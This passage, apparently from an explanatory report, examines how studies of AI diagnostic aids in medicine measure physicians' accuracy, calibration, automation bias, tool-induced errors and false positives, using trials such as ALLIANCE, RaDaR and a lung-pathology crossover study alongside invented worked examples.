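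About two-thirds of physicians who used Prof. Valmed called it trustworthy and more than 80% said they would use it again, although only 36% found it easy to correct mistakes. Physicians in both groups also rated the timeliness and quality of their support, and Yesil Science reports much higher ratings for the AI tool on both. Because both groups gave ratings, this comparison is fairer than most usefulness questionnaires allow. The timeliness ratings agree with the measured times, but the higher quality ratings were not matched by higher first-choice accuracy. Physicians may have been giving credit for the longer list of plausible diagnoses.

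### What three rare-disease cases cannot show

Three cases provide little evidence of how accurate Prof. Valmed is in rheumatology generally. In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) ran it on 60 cases without a clinician. Its first suggestion was correct in 23.3% of them, and its first five included the correct diagnosis in 51.7%. Results varied substantially from case to case.

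A tool that is right on 23.3% of cases would get none of three randomly drawn cases right 45% of the time, and two or three right 14% of the time. With a different set of three cases, the ALLIANCE team might have concluded that Prof. Valmed was useless or that it was much better than the physicians. Recruiting more physicians would not have solved this problem.

The measured benefit of an AI tool can depend on which cases a study uses. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 medical students three written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT-4o. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with ChatGPT gave the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the figures were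 52.9% with ChatGPT and 55.9% without.

All three patients in ALLIANCE had a rare disease, so the trial could not measure false positives. A tool that suggested a rare disease for every patient with aching joints might do well on these cases but cause a lot of needless testing in a clinic, where most such patients have a common condition.

Because the cases came from published reports, a language model may have been trained on them, a risk that Kremer and colleagues acknowledge for their own 60 cases. Physicians who searched the internet could in principle have found the original report too. Either would raise accuracy above what the same people would achieve with a new patient. The time saving may also be smaller in practice, because someone has to write the case description that participants were given.

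### Comparing confidence with correctness

Confidence is an impression that researchers can check directly, by comparing it with how often clinicians are right. It is well calibrated if the two match, so that about 70% of the diagnoses clinicians make with 70% confidence are correct.

The simplest check is to subtract average accuracy from average confidence. Psychologists call the result the over–under index, which runs from −1 for complete underconfidence to +1 for complete overconfidence. Before physicians in the Prof. Valmed group used the tool, their average confidence was 39% and 22% of their first choices were correct, a gap of 17 points. Afterwards, their average confidence was 57% and 33% of their first choices were correct, so the gap grew to 24 points.

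MedPage Today reports the same pattern in the control group, and Yesil Science reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups, so it would be a mistake to blame the AI. Looking something up seems to make physicians more confident whether or not the source is a language model. The choice of cases also matters, since a physician who is right about most ordinary patients will tend to look overconfident when tested on three rare diseases.

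The group-level gap can also hide large errors, because overconfidence on one case cancels underconfidence on another. Researchers can instead compare confidence with the result case by case. They count a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, take the distance between that number and the stated confidence, and average the distances. Some teams call this mean absolute gap the calibration error. In the invented example below, two physicians each judge the same five cases.

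| Case | Result for both physicians | Confidence of physician A | Confidence of physician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | Correct | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | Wrong | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | Wrong | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | Wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 40% correct | 40% | 40% |

Both physicians have a group-level gap of zero, but physician A's calibration error is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.12, while physician B's is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.48. Both estimate the overall success rate correctly, but only physician A knows which diagnoses to doubt.

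In *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) distinguish metacognitive bias from metacognitive sensitivity. Bias is a general tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy, while sensitivity is the ability to tell one's own correct decisions from the wrong ones. They point out that most earlier studies of overconfident physicians did not make this distinction.

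ALLIANCE's published averages measure the bias but not the calibration error. For the answers physicians gave after using Prof. Valmed, the calibration error could be as low as 0.24 if they were completely sure of every correct diagnosis. It would be 0.52 if they were equally sure of every diagnosis, right or wrong.

In the student trial, students who used ChatGPT appeared to judge their own work well on average, with an over–under index of −0.07, which is close to perfect. However, their confidence was practically unrelated to which answers were right. Each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.03 in the ChatGPT group, compared with about 2.4 in the control group.

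### RaDaR: more accurate, and more often confidently wrong

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested a different tool with a design similar to ALLIANCE's. RaDaR is an open-source language model that they trained on about 49,000 published case reports and 105,000 synthetic cases. (The trial is separate from the RareLens study described earlier.)

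The team recruited 84 physicians in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology from 28 Chinese hospitals and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet. One could also use RaDaR, while the other could not use language models. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty, first from memory and then with the assigned help. The 50 cases came from the records of one Beijing hospital, and the team cut off each record before the diagnosis or any definitive test appeared. Pairs of physicians matched by specialty and experience received the same five cases, with one physician in each pair using RaDaR. The analysis includes the 76 physicians who finished.

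| Measure | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) | Internet only (40 physicians) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 13.3% | 11.5% | .60 |
| Correct with help | 49.4% | 28.0% | <.0001 |
| Minutes per case | 3.82 | 3.69 | .83 |
| Helpfulness of the support (1–5) | 4.19 | 3.36 | <.0001 |
| Calibration error | 0.48 | 0.39 | .02 |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points compared with internet search (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). The assessors counted closely related diagnoses as correct, which raised the scores, but they did so for both groups and without knowing which tool each physician had used. Dropout does not explain the gain either. If every physician who left had scored zero, and the original groups were equal in size, accuracy would still have been about 42% with RaDaR and 27% with internet search.

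RaDaR could probably help its users more than Prof. Valmed could. On 211 records from the same hospital, its first five suggestions included the right diagnosis 67% of the time. Users saved no time, so faster work can't explain the helpfulness ratings.

Chen and colleagues interpret the higher calibration error as a sign that the gain in accuracy may have a downside. The measure is a weak basis for that conclusion because it can rise with accuracy even when physicians are perfectly calibrated. For example, if a physician is right on 28% of cases and reports 28% confidence every time, the distance between confidence and outcome is 0.72 on the correct cases and 0.28 on the wrong ones, which averages to 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.40. A physician who is right on 49% of cases and always reports 49% is more accurate and just as well calibrated, but has a calibration error of 0.50. These figures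 are close to the 0.39 and 0.48 in the trial, so the difference between the groups could arise without anyone becoming more overconfident. Converting ratings to probabilities adds some uncertainty too, because a physician who ticks 4 out of 5 has not stated a probability.

Physicians' confidence in their wrong answers is stronger evidence of a problem. They gave a confidence of 4 or 5 to 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. That works out to 60 confident errors in 180 readings with RaDaR (33%) and 39 in 200 without it (20%). Confident errors were therefore more common with RaDaR, even though physicians made fewer errors overall (51% of readings, compared with 72% without it).

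Which figure matters more depends on what happens after the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital asks physicians to refer every patient whose diagnosis they are not highly confident about, and the specialist is always right. Without RaDaR, 105 of the 144 wrong diagnoses would go to a specialist, leaving about 20 uncorrected errors per 100 cases. With RaDaR, only 31 of the 91 would go, leaving 33 per 100. The hospital would have more uncorrected errors with RaDaR, even though physicians made fewer wrong diagnoses with it, but it would also have fewer referrals. A hospital that checked every suspected rare disease, however confident the physician, would do better with RaDaR.

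This analysis was exploratory, and the figures pool readings from physicians who may use the scale very differently. I would still take it seriously, because doctors often decide whether to keep looking based on how confident they are.

### When impressions are good evidence

The three trials allow a rough comparison of clinicians' opinions with their performance. The figure before each slash is with the tool, and the figure after it is without the tool.

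| | Prof. Valmed | RaDaR | ChatGPT-4o, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 33.3% / 35.0% | 49.4% / 28.0% | 77.5% / 32.4% |
| Seconds per case | 94 / 206 | 229 / 221 | 505 / 287 |
| Users' opinion | Over 80% would use it again | Helpfulness 4.19 / 3.36 out of 5 | 97.1% would use it again |

The student figures overstate ChatGPT's effect. The over–under index and average confidence that Roemer and colleagues report imply that students in the ChatGPT group were right about 46% of the time before they used it, compared with 32% in the control group. The gain from 46% to 77.5% is still large. The ChatGPT group also solved each case once without the model, which may explain part of their longer time.

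The Prof. Valmed users saved time but were no more accurate than the control group, while the students gained a lot of accuracy but took longer. Large majorities of both groups wanted to keep using their tool, so a hospital could not tell from this measure alone (the last row of the table) which tool would improve its diagnoses.

Clinicians' impressions are most reliable on matters they experience directly, such as waiting for an answer or struggling to correct one. Physicians in ALLIANCE correctly judged that the answers came quickly. Their low score for correcting mistakes is also believable, since they otherwise liked the tool. I would trust a complaint like this more than general praise.

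Correctness is harder to judge because clinicians usually don't find out whether an answer was right. The trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), lists ratings of support quality as due within ten minutes of the intervention. At that point, a physician can judge whether an answer is clear and plausible, but a wrong answer can easily be both. In ordinary practice, feedback is slow at best, particularly for rare diseases, which may take years to confirm. Longer experience with a tool therefore won't necessarily correct a mistaken opinion of it.

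Researchers could test whether individual clinicians' impressions match their performance by comparing each person's rating with that person's own gain, but they would need many more cases per person than these trials used. With three cases, one lucky guess would make a sceptic appear to have benefited greatly.

An average rating can also hide harm on particular cases. The share of students in that group who correctly diagnosed the patient with rheumatoid arthritis fell from 73.5% before using ChatGPT to 52.9% afterwards, because the model usually suggested a form of arthritis that begins in childhood and many students accepted the suggestion. Nearly all the students in the group said they would use ChatGPT again.

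## How are errors the tool causes separated from errors clinicians make anyway?

To find errors the tool caused, like the students' misdiagnoses of rheumatoid arthritis after ChatGPT's advice, researchers compare each aided reading with the same reader's unaided reading of the same case, because averages can't show which errors those are. If the unaided reading contains the same error, the tool did not cause it.

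### Eight possible outcomes

Suppose readers judge every case twice, once with the AI and once without it, and researchers record the AI's advice. The unaided reading, the advice and the aided reading can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table sorts 100 invented readings into these combinations, and the AI's advice was right in 80 of the readings.

| Unaided reading | AI advice | Aided reading | Readings | Outcome |
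|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Stays right |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 2 | Unexplained change |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Persisting error despite right advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Wrong advice resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Induced error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Corrected despite wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Persisting error with wrong advice |

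Four of the eight outcomes end in a wrong aided reading. In an induced error, the reader judged the case correctly unaided but got it wrong after wrong advice from the AI. In a persisting error, the reader was wrong both times, whether the advice was right or wrong, so this type covers two of the four outcomes. In an unexplained change, the reader and the AI both had the right answer, but the reader then gave a wrong one. The advice can't have suggested that answer, so the most likely cause is reader inconsistency, a reader's tendency to judge the same case differently on two occasions.

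In this example, clinicians make 30 errors without the tool and 22 with it. Of the 22, 15 also occurred without the tool, 5 are new errors the tool caused, and 2 are new and unexplained. Average accuracy would reflect only the net reduction of 8 errors, which is 15 corrected errors minus 7 new ones.

The five induced errors are 5% of all readings. They are 42% of the 12 readings where an induced error was possible, because the reader had judged the case correctly unaided and then got wrong advice. A hospital needs the 5% to estimate how many such errors to expect, but that figure depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a better version were wrong on 5 readings instead of 20, and readers treated its advice the same way, the 5% would fall to about 1.3%. The 42% would stay the same, since readers would be no better at spotting a wrong answer.

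Because the 42% comes from only 12 readings, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 68%. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer measures that use all the readings. Their measure of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, divides the odds of an induced error by the odds of resisting wrong advice. In the example this is (5/95) ÷ (7/93), or 0.70. They treat a value close to or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. This test is lenient, because the readers in the example pass it even though they gave up a correct answer in 5 of the 12 readings.

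Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians in total, and all four scored 0.30 or less for automation bias. The opposite error, keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right, was sometimes much more common. In one study, 12 radiologists judged knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They made far more errors by ignoring its right advice than by following its wrong advice. The corresponding ratio for right advice, which compares wrong answers that readers kept with wrong answers that they corrected, was 6.94.

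### Two meanings of over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant followed the AI or already agreed with it. Most of these methods have had little testing on experts, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants.

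The older convention counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. In the invented example, that is 12 of 20 readings, or 60%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a participant gives up a right answer for a wrong one, which happened in 5 of those 12 readings. It notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first judgment and the advice already agree. By that standard, the older measure wrongly attributes to the tool seven errors that readers had made without it.

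Wrong advice may still do some harm in those seven readings. A reader with doubts might have looked again if the AI had disagreed or been absent. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls this false confirmation and cites a study in which physicians assessed the risk of repeated ear infections with AI. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong judgment once the AI had agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The AI did not necessarily cause these errors, because the physicians had made every one of them beforehand. To know how many the physicians would have corrected on their own, the researchers would have needed them to take a second look without the AI.

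### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers can also sort errors by what the tool did wrong. A commission error occurs when people act on wrong output, such as when a clinician makes a false positive diagnosis after the tool marks healthy tissue. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. If software only marks suspicious areas, researchers therefore have to treat an unmarked image as advice that nothing is there.

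*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises mammography studies that compared readers' performance with right and wrong suggestions, or with and without the tool. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists saw a suggested category of suspicion for each of 40 mammograms, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 45.5% when it was wrong. In another study, incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers that they had caught unaided.

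The Dratsch experiment shows a large effect, but it compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show which radiologists would have chosen the right category on their own. Omission errors have the same problem. If the software leaves a small tumour unmarked and the radiologist misses it, the radiologist might have missed it anyway. The tool caused the error only if the same radiologist found the tumour unaided. Comparing aided and unaided readings is also a better way to detect the effect of unmarked findings than asking radiologists whether they look less carefully, which Del Gaizo and colleagues did in their haemorrhage survey.

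### Real counts from lung pathology

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough data to fill in much of the table. The software it evaluates classifies microscope slides of lung tissue, for example as benign or malignant. Eight pathologists each judged 658 cases with and without the software, in random order and with a four-week washout period, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

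With the software, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. They corrected 477 wrong answers and changed 32 right answers to wrong ones. The AI's advice was wrong in 120 pairs, and the pathologist's final answer matched it in 93 of these, so the older measure of over-reliance would be about 78%. However, the pathologist had also been wrong unaided in 81 of the 93 pairs, which leaves 12 induced errors.

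Those 12 errors are only 0.2% of all readings, mainly because the AI was wrong in just 2.3% of them. A pathologist could have made such an error on at most 39 occasions: the 12 errors themselves, 26 readings in which the final answer was right despite wrong advice, and one in which it was wrong but did not match the AI's. So when pathologists had a right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, they switched to the AI's answer at least 31% of the time.

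At least 19 of the other 20 new errors came after correct advice, so unexplained changes outnumbered errors induced by the AI. Both kinds were rare compared with errors that persisted. An aided accuracy of 91.7% implies about 437 wrong readings, and the AI had given the correct answer for more than 300 of them. In this trial, as in the knee MRI study, clinicians made more errors by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice.

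### Tumour cells and a 25% threshold

Errors are harder to define when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

Twenty-five pathologists, two residents and one staff member who was not a physician made estimates for 20 images unaided. After a two-week washout, they did the same 20 images again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was real and had been trained on one of the three public collections that supplied the images. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and had substantial errors for the rest.

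Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing, as the reference standard. In 67 of the 560 aided readings, an expert whose earlier estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's switched to the AI's side. The switch was correct in 29 readings and wrong in 38. The team divided the 38 induced errors by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%.

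The study compares this rate with the 6% to 11% found in a review of earlier studies in other specialties. The similarity means little, because the share of all readings with an induced error depends on how often each tool was wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for five of the 20 images, experts could have made an induced error in at most 140 readings, and the rate among those readings would be at least 27%.

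The effect of time pressure on these errors is also uncertain. There were 19 induced errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, the individual errors varied so much that this 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, even if we treat all 38 readings as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

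The experts' estimates moved closer to the reference standard on average, from about 14.4 percentage points away to 12.0, even though the AI moved experts to the wrong side of the threshold more often than to the right side. Two invented images show how both can happen.

| | Reference standard | Unaided estimate | AI estimate | Aided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 60% | 40% | 62% | 52% |
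| Image 2 | 22% | 20% | 34% | 27% |

On image 1, the expert's error shrinks from 20 points to 8, but both estimates are above the 25% threshold, so the classification doesn't change. On image 2, the error grows from 2 points to 5, but the estimate crosses the threshold, which counts as an induced error. The average error falls from 11 points to 6.5, while the number of correct classifications falls from two to one. For a hospital that uses the estimate to choose a genetic test, the classifications matter more, particularly for samples close to the threshold.

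### How far the experts moved

The threshold measure ignores most changes, so researchers also calculate how far each reader moved towards the advice. Weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For image 2 this is (27 − 20) ÷ (34 − 20), or 0.5, because the expert moved halfway towards the advice. A value of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and 1 means the reader adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners in a study of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate.

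The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It is negative when a reader moves away from the advice and above 1 when they move beyond it. It doesn't distinguish a move towards a good estimate from a move towards a bad one, and it adds little for yes-or-no decisions, where a reader can't move halfway.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the reader moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice, so it doesn't show whether the reader moved towards the advice or away from it. If the first estimate is 20% and the advice is 40%, a reader who moves to 25% scores 5 ÷ (5 + 15), or 0.25, and a reader who moves to 10% scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30), which is also 0.25.

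The average on this version was 0.51. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, gives an average of 0.62 for the 38 induced errors alone. Even when the experts ended on the wrong side, they had often settled between their own answer and the AI's rather than copying it.

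The team also fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which is a regression that allows for some participants giving generally higher estimates than others:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate + participant's own offset + error

For a given unaided estimate, an AI figure 10 points higher was associated with an aided estimate 4.4 points higher, a coefficient of 0.44. The coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate, and 0.30 when the AI was further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a pull towards a figure one has just seen, which weakens when the advice is poor but does not disappear.

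This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. The AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on the real percentage of tumour cells, so they would be related even if the expert never saw the AI's figure. Suppose experts estimate a wide range of images twice without advice, their errors are random and differ each time, and the AI's errors are equally large. A regression that predicts the second estimate from the first estimate and the AI's hidden figure will give both a coefficient close to 0.5, because each is an equally good guide to the real percentage.

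Splitting the images by the quality of the advice would not reveal the mistake. In the same imaginary experiment, the AI's coefficient would be about 0.8 where the AI was closer to the truth and about 0.2 where it was further away. Real experts repeat some of their errors, which lowers the AI's coefficient. If half of the variance of their errors were repeatable, the coefficient would be about 0.25 for all images together. The AI probably did influence the 28 experts, since they saw its figure and their estimates became more accurate. But we can't tell from the 0.44 how much of the link came from its influence.

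### What a repeat unaided reading would add

Like the regression, the eight-way table cannot fully separate errors the tool causes from errors readers would make anyway. Suppose readers judge 100 cases twice without seeing the output of a program run on the same cases. They get 70 right each time, but 7 right answers become wrong and 7 wrong answers become right. If the program was wrong on two of the seven cases that went from right to wrong, a researcher using the table would still record two induced errors.

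To separate the two, a study can have readers judge the cases again without the tool, after the same interval, and count how many right answers become wrong. In the first invented example, readers gave up 5 of 12 right answers after wrong advice. If they also got 3 of those 12 cases wrong in a repeat unaided reading, the advice would account for only 2 of the 5 errors, and its estimated effect would fall from 42 to 17 percentage points. The tool's benefits need the same adjustment, because readers would have corrected some of their errors without it.

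Only 2 of 58 right answers became wrong after right advice, but these unexplained changes probably understate how often readers would change a right answer to a wrong one without the tool. Right advice keeps some readers from making that change. Cases that the AI gets wrong also tend to be difficult, and readers waver more on difficult cases. In the lung trial, the pathologists were wrong unaided in at least 68% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with about 17% of all readings. The unexplained changes therefore can't replace a repeat reading, which has to cover the same cases.

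Some studies include repeat unaided readings, although usually to report how consistent the readers were. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists judged 375 chest X-rays in two sessions a month apart. In each session, they read the X-rays unaided and then with one of two settings of the same software. Among the 236 patients who had no nodules or similar shadows in the lungs, the radiologists averaged 106.7 false positives for such shadows in one set of unaided readings and 96.5 in the other. Using the software raised these averages by 6.0 and 4.2, which is less than the difference between the two sets of unaided readings.

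The two sets of unaided readings differed from each other by more than the software changed either of them. Between the two sets, each radiologist must have changed at least ten answers on average, and probably more, because changes in opposite directions cancel in a total. This comparison is only an approximate control, since the radiologists had already used the software before the second unaided reading. Tomiyama and colleagues did not analyse it as a control, but they limited the effect of this variation by comparing aided and unaided readings only within the same session.

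In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read X-rays without AI in two sessions, and the agreement between each radiologist's own answers was 0.92. If this is a simple proportion, they changed about 8 answers in every 100. The better of the two AI models raised their accuracy from 86% to 88%. A study that counted every changed answer would therefore pick up far more reader inconsistency than net benefit from the AI.

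Consistency can be much lower on harder tasks. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports how well readers agreed with themselves on a standard suspicion score, using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.584 with AI and 0.573 without it, so readers were only moderately consistent and the tool made almost no difference.

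Repeating a whole case set takes a lot of clinicians' time, but there are quicker options. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a study that inserted four duplicate cases and measured how much the answers to them differed. Four duplicates are enough to spot a careless participant but too few to estimate how often right answers become wrong. Another option is to split the readers at random. If half of the 28 tumour-cell experts had repeated the task unaided, the team could have compared the two halves without adding a third round.

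Researchers can also sort the changed diagnoses they have already recorded. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* divides radiologists' changes by direction and by whether the new diagnosis matched the AI's. A radiologist who changes away from the AI's answer isn't following it, so a large number of such changes suggests that many of the changes overall come from inconsistency.

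Another approach is to show clinicians their earlier answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI after four weeks and could see their original category and confidence score, so they were unlikely to change an answer just because they had forgotten it. However, people tend to stick to an answer they can see, and the researchers say their results describe reassessment from an anchor rather than an independent reading with AI.

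### When the reference standard is wrong

Every entry in the table depends on the reference standard. If a case has two possible answers and its reference standard is wrong, all its right and wrong entries are reversed, so an apparent induced error (right, wrong, wrong) was really a correction (wrong, right, right). If this were true of two of the five induced errors in the first example, there would be 3 induced errors and 16 corrections after right advice.

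Mistakes in the reference standard are likely to be concentrated in the cases where the AI's advice is counted as wrong, because a very accurate AI will often disagree with the standard where the standard is doubtful. In the lung trial, the 120 readings with wrong advice come from only 15 cases, each judged by eight pathologists. If the reference standard was wrong for three of those cases, the advice was actually right in a fifth of those readings.

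Numerical thresholds can magnify errors in the reference standard. In the tumour-cell study, the standard came from labels for individual cells, which at least one expert pathologist had reportedly verified. When the proportion of tumour cells in an image is near the 25% threshold, a few mislabelled cells can put the image on the wrong side. All 28 experts' estimates for that image would then be scored incorrectly, with correct estimates counted as errors and errors counted as correct.

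The AI can also bias the reference standard. If the experts who set it have seen the tool's output, they may adopt some of its mistakes, and readers who make the same mistakes will then be scored as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a crossover study, deals with this by using an independent radiologist reference standard. It publishes the outcome for every image under two reference standards, along with the grades from three independent readers and their consensus, so other researchers can check which results depend on the choice of standard.

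### When each case gets only one reading

Some studies can't fill in the eight-way table because nobody reads the same case both with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes an emergency department that used AI on alternating days. Of the diagnoses made without AI, 35 of 405 (8.6%) needed revision the next day, compared with 15 of 262 (5.7%) made with it. The risk of revision with AI was 0.66 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.19), so the difference could be due to chance.

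Even if the difference of 2.9 points were exact, it would not show how many errors the AI caused. The AI might have prevented 2.9 errors per 100 examinations and caused none, or prevented 8.6 and caused 5.7, which would mean it caused every error on the AI days. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the averages alone can't exclude it or anything in between.

Researchers can still use separate groups to measure the average harm from wrong advice if they analyse the cases the AI got wrong apart from the rest. In the first invented example, readers got 12 of those 20 readings right without the tool and 8 right with it, a fall of 20 percentage points. Two randomly assigned groups, one with the tool and one without, would show the same fall on average. Reader inconsistency would not inflate the fall, since neither group's score depends on an earlier answer.

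Guo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for all their cases by analysing only the first period of their crossover, when some pathologists had the AI and the others did not. The AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.48, compared with 2.31 in the full trial, so memory of the cases probably does not explain the gain. The first period could not have revealed the 12 induced errors, because no pathologist had yet judged any case twice.

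## Where do false positives come from, and when is the tool to blame?

A tool is to blame for a false positive if the clinician would have cleared the patient without it. Many false positives don't meet that condition, because clinicians raised false alarms before AI tools existed and the same causes remain when they use one.

### Sources that exist without a tool

Harmless features often resemble disease. Calcium in the wall of a breast artery can look like the tiny specks that accompany some cancers, and overlapping normal tissue in an X-ray can look like a lump. On a scan of the brain's arteries, a loop in a healthy vessel can look like an aneurysm, a bulge that may burst. Artefacts, such as the streaks and blurs that appear when a patient moves, can also mislead a reader.

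Caution about missing disease also produces false alarms, and there is no agreement on how many are acceptable. A trial in Malmö, Sweden, screened nearly 15,000 women with digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), a three-dimensional form of mammography, and had a false-positive recall rate of 1.6%, as Allegretto reports in *Could learning curve lead to false-positive findings on DBT?* Radiologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised false alarms in nearly 10% of their DBT examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*. Neither group used AI. The women and the screening programmes differed, so caution probably doesn't explain all of the sixfold gap.

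Context bias, the effect of an enriched case set on readers' behaviour, can also increase false positives. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read, without AI, a set of mammograms with many added cancers had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the original screening assessments. Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cancers as prevalence falls. The number of false positives that readers produce without AI in a test set is therefore a poor guide to how many they would produce in a clinic.

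Some false positives result from the reference standard. The UCLA study counted an alarm as false if the woman was not diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. If a radiologist correctly suspected a slow-growing cancer but it was diagnosed after 18 months, that alarm would count as false. The rule also treats every result other than cancer alike. In 46 of the examinations with false alarms, the radiologist and an AI program had suspected the same spot. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) reports that 39% of these cases went to biopsy, and 44% of the biopsies (about 8 of 18) found high-risk lesions, which are not cancer but raise the chance of developing it. The study counted those 8 alarms as false, though few doctors would call them useless.

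### Why most screening alarms are false

Most of a good reader's alarms are false when a disease is rare. Suppose a reader with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity judges 1,000 examinations from a screening clinic, where 6 women have cancer, and 1,000 from a test set, where half do.

| | Screening clinic | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 6 | 500 |
| Women without cancer | 994 | 500 |
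| Cancers found | 5.1 | 425 |
| False alarms | 49.7 | 25 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 91% | 6% |

The reader is equally skilled in both places, but the clinic has about 50 false alarms for 5 cancers found. Even if the reader caught every cancer, 89% of the clinic's alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be right, specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.5%.

False alarms add up because women return for screening. If 5% of healthy women had a false alarm each year, independently of earlier results, 40% would have at least one in ten years. The real figure in the United States is higher. Advisory Board's *'3D mammography' results in fewer false positives, according to a new study* (2022), which describes an analysis of examinations from 2005 to 2018, reports that about half of women who have annual tomosynthesis for a decade can expect a false positive.

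Prevalence also changes how many false alarms a tool adds for each extra cancer it helps find. Suppose a tool raises the reader's sensitivity from 85% to 95% and lowers specificity from 95% to 94%. In a test set of 500 cancers and 500 normal cases, the reader finds 50 more cancers and raises 5 more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients in the clinic, 6 of whom have cancer, the reader finds 0.6 more cancers and raises about 10 more false alarms, or 17 for each extra cancer. That may still be worthwhile, but the raw test-set counts aren't enough to judge.

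Researchers can correct for a study sample with a high share of cancers by giving each healthy case more weight and each cancer less. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) did this with mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI program read each mammogram first. The second reader, always a radiologist, saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. Reweighted to a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, the results implied 208 recalls per 1,000 women when the AI read first and 168 when a radiologist did. In either case, only about 3% of the recalled women would have had cancer.

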